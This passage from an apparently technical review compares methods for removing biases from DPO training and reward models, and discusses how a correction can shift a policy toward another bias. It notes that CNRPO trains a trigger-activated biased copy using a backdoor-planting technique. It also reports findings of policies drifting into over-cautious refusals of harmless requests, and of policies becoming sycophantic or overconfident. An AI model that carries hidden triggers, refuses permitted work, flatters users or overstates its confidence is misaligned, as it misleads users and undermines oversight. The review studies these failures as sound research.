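Debiased DPO closed 55% of the gap between DPO trained on mixed labels and DPO trained on clean labels for reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. A GPT judge that was not used for labelling also scored it above DPO trained on mixed labels, by 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. The dialogue results are uncertain by about 2 points either way, and each comes from a single trained policy. With target labels for only 5% of the pairs, the gain on summaries was still 2.4 points with the Haiku judge but only 0.4 with the GPT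 judge.

These results are win rates, and Xia and colleagues don't report how long the summaries were. A policy can move closer to the target preferences overall while keeping much of the planted bias towards length, so the results show better agreement with the target but don't measure how much of the bias remains.

### Adjusting for context

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for bias in the circumstances that produced a label. In HH-RLHF, some crowdworkers were testing for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The task influenced both the prompts they wrote and the answers they preferred, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look directly related. In SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, the confounder is which of 18 communities the question appeared in.

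The standard remedy in causal inference is backdoor adjustment. One estimates the preference separately in each context $c$ and then averages over the contexts in their overall proportions:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \text{do}(x, y_1, y_2)) = \sum_c P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

The "do" marks a prediction about what would happen if someone set the prompt and answers by hand. Causal DPO turns this into a loss by writing the context into the prompt and averaging DPO's loss over contexts:

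$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,c)}\right)\right]$$

This is valid only if the recorded contexts include every common cause of the prompts, answers and labels. That is a strong assumption for Reddit, where the time of posting and the readers' opinions surely matter too.

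The algorithm also doesn't match the theory. Backdoor adjustment needs the preference within each context, estimated from labels given in that context. But the algorithm attaches randomly drawn contexts to every pair and keeps the original label, so a vote from AskAcademia also counts as evidence about preferences in AskAnthropology. In practice this trains the policy to have the same preferences whatever context the prompt names, which may well make it more robust.

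Even a perfect backdoor adjustment wouldn't remove the biases that most of the other methods target. If annotators in every context like long answers, length is a cause of their choices, and backdoor adjustment is designed to preserve causal effects. The adjustment could help only where length and preference are linked through the context, for example if one community both writes longer answers and votes differently.

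Le and colleagues compared their method, Causal DPO, with DPO on three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On SHP, Causal DPO predicted 63.7% to 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 58.6% to 60.6% for DPO. On HH-RLHF, the improvement was 0.8 to 2.7 points. All of these accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, Causal DPO had a higher win rate than DPO in five of six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points. The exception was the largest model on HH-RLHF, where Causal DPO had a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β during training.

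Higher accuracy on a dataset's own labels is weak evidence that a model is less biased, because sharing the labellers' biases also raises that accuracy. A more direct test would be to train the model on data from one set of communities and measure its accuracy on data from others.

### Training away from a biased copy

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, treat each bias as a competing objective that the policy should move away from. They assume that a share $\epsilon_i$ of the labels follows the $i$-th bias and the rest follow true preferences:

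$$p_{\text{obs}} = \Big(1 - \sum_i \epsilon_i\Big)\,p^* + \sum_i \epsilon_i\, p_i^{\text{bias}}$$

The developer doesn't have to know the shares but must supply a small extra dataset for each bias, with only that bias present. These datasets take the place of naming an attribute, and their examples can capture something like harmfulness that is hard to define by a rule.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from the extra datasets, with a special trigger phrase $t_i$ added to each prompt. It ends up behaving normally without the phrase and showing the bias with it, a technique borrowed from attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a model. The second stage trains on the main data. Writing $h_\pi(x)$ for the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

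$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CNRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\,h_{\pi}(x) - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,h_{\pi}(x + t_i)\Big)\Big]$$

The last term is computed by running the model with the trigger phrase and treating the result as a constant, so training doesn't change it directly. Afzali and colleagues derive the loss from the usual objective plus a reward for distance from the biased policy.

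The term serves the same purpose as $\theta_k\,\Delta\delta$ in BA-DPO. Suppose there is one bias, $\gamma + \alpha = \beta$, and the trigger raises the log-odds of a long chosen answer by 10. At the start of the second stage, everything cancels except $10\alpha$. If α is 0.1, this equals 1, and the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, as in the Markdown example. The biased copy now supplies the correction that the attribute supplied in BA-DPO, and the size of the correction can differ for every pair. In the published settings, $\gamma + \alpha$ is larger than β, which according to the derivation also encourages variety in the answers.

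The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on UltraFeedback pairs with a planted preference for longer answers. The comparison includes IPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model, and rDPO, a version of DPO for randomly flipped labels. For 150 prompts, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives each policy's win rate, then its average answer length in tokens.

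| Method | 30% biased labels | 50% biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2%, 407 | 35.5%, 418 |
| IPO | 45.2%, 372 | 43.3%, 426 |
| rDPO | 57.0%, 450 | 58.3%, 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9%, 363 | 46.2%, 352 |

CNRPO's answers were 11% and 16% shorter than DPO's and won considerably more often, but CNRPO didn't beat the starting model. rDPO did, and it wrote the longest answers. The win rates aren't length-controlled, so some of rDPO's lead could come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so CNRPO's lead over IPO is uncertain.

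When the preference data had planted biases towards both length and harmful content, CNRPO's answers averaged 324 tokens and scored 2.21 for harmfulness (lower is better), compared with 380 tokens and 2.60 for DPO's. The tests gave CNRPO a considerable advantage, because its extra datasets contained the same kind of bias as the main data, selected in much the same way. In the harmfulness experiments, the reward model that selected the biased examples also graded the finished policy. A developer working with natural labels would have to guess what the bias looks like before collecting examples of it. The finished policy may also still respond to the trigger phrases, so the developer would need to test for that before release.

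## Telling whether a correction removed a bias or moved it

A correction can reduce the attribute it targets while the policy starts to favour another. For example, when Ferrara and colleagues trained with R-DPO at its published strength, answers got shorter but Markdown became more common. Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome bias substitution, and argue that the usual tests of a correction can't distinguish it from success.

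### How suppressing one attribute can raise another

Reward models score several attributes at once, and those attributes are correlated in the answers a language model writes. For example, a model's longer answers are often less confident, because it tends to hedge and elaborate when it is uncertain. Rewarding length therefore also keeps confidence down, and confidence rises when that reward is removed.

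Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Suppose the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, with each attribute measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose too that the reward adds up the attributes, each multiplied by a weight $c_k$. The optimal policy's average for attribute $j$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi_j] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,c_k$$

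where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between attributes $j$ and $k$ in the reference model's answers. If length has a weight of $a$ and a correction removes it, every other attribute changes by $-\rho\,a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that attribute's correlation with length.

Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.2 on length and 0.1 on confidence, the two attributes have a correlation of −0.5, and β = 0.1. Before the correction, the reward for length lowers confidence by one standard deviation and the reward for confidence raises it by one, so confidence stays at its level in the reference model. Removing the reward for length raises confidence by one standard deviation and lowers average length from 1.5 standard deviations above the reference to 0.5 below it. Because the weight on confidence is still 0.1, a test of how strongly the reward depends on each attribute would show a change only for length.

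The same formula applies to quality. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 across the reference model's answers, this correction lowers quality by 0.6 standard deviations.

Correlations like these exist in practice. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. In every case, Reddit readers had judged that they had. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more sycophantic by favouring short answers. But when the researchers measured sycophancy using a separate one-word verdict from each model, they found no reliable association with answer length.

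### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it. They look at the change in true reward and at the average level of every spurious attribute except the targeted one.

| True reward | Other spurious attributes unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
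| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Under the table's definition, any change in another spurious attribute, including a decrease, counts as substitution if true reward doesn't rise. In the example above, if length and confidence had been positively correlated, the correction would have made the policy less confident, and this could still have counted as substitution. This definition is broader than the everyday idea of substitution, in which a policy stops exploiting one spurious attribute and starts exploiting another.

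The table also leaves out the targeted attribute. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected a reward model's labels, win rates mostly rose but answers stayed almost as long. Under the table, this would count as a success if the other spurious attributes hadn't changed, even though the correction did little about length. A study should therefore report the targeted attribute too.

Overcorrection can happen for two reasons. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would raise true reward. Or the attribute may have carried real information about quality, in which case even a weak correction does harm. Training with several correction strengths can distinguish the two cases.

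Measured averages never match exactly, so "unchanged" means that the difference is within its margin of error. If each attribute has a 5% false-alarm rate, a study that tracks ten independent attributes has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. A small study can also miss a real side effect because its margins of error are wide.

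### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers to check, for example, how often the corrected model ranks the better answer first or how strongly its scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

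The proof uses the same reward model, correction and test set with four different reference models. The reward model's output is the sum of length, confidence and quality, while the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes the length term. The table shows the results at β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
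|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are those in each reference model's own answers. Nothing in the test set depends on them, so every possible score is identical in all four rows. (In the published proof, the correlation between length and confidence in the middle two rows is +0.5, which makes confidence fall. Reversing the sign makes it rise, as in the table, and the argument works the same way.)

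The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Scores on fixed answers do partly predict how good the policy will be. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Correlations this high are useful for choosing between reward models, but a correction could still easily pass the test and harm the policy.

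The proof also holds only if the test answers come from a source other than the reference model. If they come from the reference model and β is known, a tester can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would do. This quickly becomes impractical as the spread of rewards grows relative to β. Suppose rewards for answers to the same prompt are normally distributed and β is 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 weighted answers provide about as much information as 3,700 ordinary ones. With a standard deviation of 0.3, they provide about as much as one, because a handful of high-reward answers get nearly all the weight.

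### Measuring the policies' own answers

The matching positive result is that one can identify a correction's outcome by measuring the answers the two policies write. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by true reward and the average of each attribute, which are the quantities being measured. In an offline DPO study, this takes little extra work because both policies already exist and only need to answer some held-out prompts.

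The result is hard to apply because it assumes that researchers know the true reward and have a complete list of spurious attributes. In practice, they have only a benchmark or a judge, which may have its own biases, and preference data can't supply a complete list. If the policy shifts to an attribute that isn't on the list, the test will classify the change as success or overcorrection instead of substitution.

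Averages can hide changes too. A policy that becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones may have the same average confidence as before, although both changes make it less reliable.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with GRPO, an online method. The reward was the score from the Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues audited, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. Lamparth's team trained four policies for 600 steps at each of three values of λ.

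They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which need free-form answers. For each TriviaQA question, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
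| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for predicting a right answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers by 17% with no apparent drop in MMLU scores, but the policies with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong. Their stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to whether they were right. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty didn't cause them, so the penalty is responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

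Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution of confidence for length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points. The four runs seem to have varied widely, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 was 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error.

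The classification depends on treating TriviaQA as the true reward. If MMLU were used instead, the same policies would show neutral substitution, because MMLU accuracy didn't fall.

The researchers' explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging and that the reward model already gives higher scores to answers without it. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model strongly penalises hedging, but nobody has shown that this caused the change here. Short answers have less room for hedges however the reward model scores them, and the policies may have become less accurate for some other reason. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy. They suggest measuring whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length.

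They also tracked how often the policies gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it. The rate was 58% without the length penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, with no significant trend. So even when length and sycophancy are correlated in a set of answers, a length penalty may not noticeably change sycophancy.

Which attribute takes over may be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Miao and colleagues trained policies with a similar length penalty, using PPO and a different reward model. Those policies drifted towards over-cautious refusals, which are almost the opposite of overconfidence, although Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples.

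### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length bias on the five reward models from the earlier audit. One is null-space projection. The other, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many answers and subtracts it from the scores. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

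As designed, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length, from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Some prompts call for long answers that also tend to score highly, so a curve fitted across prompts can misrepresent how reward varies with length within each one. The next table shows the correlation within prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, so 50% means no difference.

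| Reward model | Correlation before | After projection | After calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

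After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, calibration instead left all five models favouring longer answers, and it lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

This is good evidence that a pooled statistic can hide a length bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the remaining bias, because the correlation within prompts doesn't predict the win rates well. The smallest Skywork model had the largest correlation after calibration, yet its win rate rose. Projection brought AllenAI's correlation close to zero and produced the lowest win rate in the table.

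The calibration did better in other tests. Huang and colleagues reported that DPO produced length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher with labels from calibrated reward models than with labels from uncalibrated ones. Users can also set the strength of the correction, and Lamparth and colleagues tested only the default. Fein and Lamparth helped develop projection, so they also have an interest in how it compares with the calibration.

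The re-test did not measure confidence, agreement or any other attribute of the selected answers, so where the win rate fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then looked at whether 30 published works on corrections contain the evidence needed to establish success. None does.

- Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the calibration and null-space projection, the evidence comes from the best-of-N re-test.
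- Twelve report better policies but don't check them against a stated list of other spurious attributes.
- Thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. SamPO and SimPO are in this group.

R-DPO, one of the five, lowered the win rate on TL;DR at β = 0.05 from about 56% to 45% at one penalty strength and 44% at the other. Park and colleagues described the change as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could still be partly due to the seed.

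The survey also includes a likely case of substitution inside a reward model. When Wang and colleagues reweighted preference pairs to reduce reliance on style, the reward model's accuracy on one group of easy comparisons involving harmless requests fell by 44 percentage points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal, so the reward model shifted towards rewarding refusals. It isn't clear whether this is substitution or overcorrection, and nobody trained a policy with the reweighted reward model.

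None of the 30 works meets the standard, but it is new and demanding. Many of them appeared years before anyone had proposed it, and the best-of-N re-test doesn't meet it either. It is more telling that none of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, even though many of them try to correct length bias and reward models are known to penalise hedging.

### What carries over to DPO

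The theory starts from a reward that someone corrects before training a policy, but DPO's implicit reward exists only after the policy has been trained. Lamparth and colleagues connect the two by noting that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The consequences depend on where the correction is made.

The same results hold if a developer applies the correction to an implicit reward after training. The impossibility result then covers any test whose outcome stays the same when a constant is added to all the rewards for a prompt. This includes tests based on comparing two answers.

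Most corrections for DPO, including R-DPO, SamPO and BA-DPO, instead change the loss or the data and train a new policy. They don't make a single edit to a reward, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply directly. Lamparth and colleagues expect its conclusion to hold anyway, because scores on fixed answers still don't show what the policy writes. The positive result still applies, since it requires only the two policies, however they were produced.

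R-DPO is the method most similar to the GRPO experiment. If DPO and R-DPO both reached their ideal solutions, the R-DPO policy would be optimal for DPO's implicit reward minus α per token, which is the same kind of penalty as in that experiment. Similarly, when BA-DPO's bias parameter accounts for the annotators' whole preference, its ideal policy is optimal for DPO's implicit reward minus $\theta\,\delta(y)$, so attributes correlated with the declared one can shift as well.

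Offline runs often stop well short of the ideal solution, so the side effects may be smaller than the formulas imply. One could test whether a length correction causes the same harm offline by repeating the GRPO experiment with DPO and R-DPO and measuring both policies' trivia accuracy and stated confidence.

### A checklist for an offline DPO study

Lamparth and colleagues end with recommendations for anyone proposing a correction. The table adapts them to offline DPO, adds the targeted attribute, and compares them with the main BA-DPO experiments.

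| What the study should do | BA-DPO experiments |
|---|---|
| Train with and without the correction and compare the two policies' answers to held-out prompts | Met, with 300 prompts, though the main results for names use probabilities and not sampled signatures |
| Report the targeted attribute in those answers | Met |
| Measure quality independently of the labels and the attribute | Partly met, with one reward model as judge and no test of factual accuracy |
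| Measure other attributes, at least length, stated confidence and agreement with the user | Mostly not met |
| Report how far each policy moved from the reference model | Met |
| Use at least two reference models from different families | Met, with Qwen and Llama throughout and Mistral for names |
| Try several strengths of the correction | Not met |
| Fit the correction to labels from at least two sources | Not met for any single attribute |
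| Repeat the runs and report margins of error | Met, with three seeds |

Results on attributes other than the corrected one matter most. Ferrara and colleagues describe R-DPO's extra Markdown as substitution and say that declaring the attribute avoids it. Supporting that claim requires measuring Markdown in the BA-DPO policy that corrects for length, but their main results give Markdown figures for BA-DPO only when Markdown itself is the declared attribute.

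The judge may also share the Skywork models' bias against hedging and give a higher score to a policy that a correction had made overconfident. A set of factual questions with known answers, like the one in the GRPO experiment, would be a simple safeguard.

The researchers could easily close two of the other gaps. They could train new policies with the bias parameter fixed at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 times its learned value, which would show how quality changes with the strength of the correction. MultiPref contains judgments from both crowdworkers and experts, so they could also fit the correction to each group separately and see whether the two resulting policies differ.

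### What a partial test can establish

No study can measure every attribute of an answer, so no correction could meet a standard that required a complete test. Such a standard would be useless for choosing between corrections. A partial test is still useful if researchers limit their claims to what they measured. This is the best reply to Lamparth and colleagues, who accept it themselves and say that even a careful study can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel".

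A limited claim can still help a developer. Suppose a correction halves the increase in response length that DPO causes, and changes factual accuracy, stated confidence and agreement with false claims by no more than two percentage points. The policy might have some other new bias, but the developer has ruled out several of the most likely and most harmful ones.

The correlation formula can also help a developer choose what to measure. For weak optimisation, the side effect on an attribute is roughly proportional to its correlation with the targeted attribute in the reference model's answers. A developer can measure a few dozen attributes in those answers before training and track the ones with the strongest correlations. This won't catch every side effect. Formatted answers are probably longer than plain ones, so the formula suggests that a length penalty should reduce Markdown, but Markdown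 rose when R-DPO's answers collapsed. Attributes that would do serious harm, such as false confidence, are worth tracking even if their correlation with the target is small.
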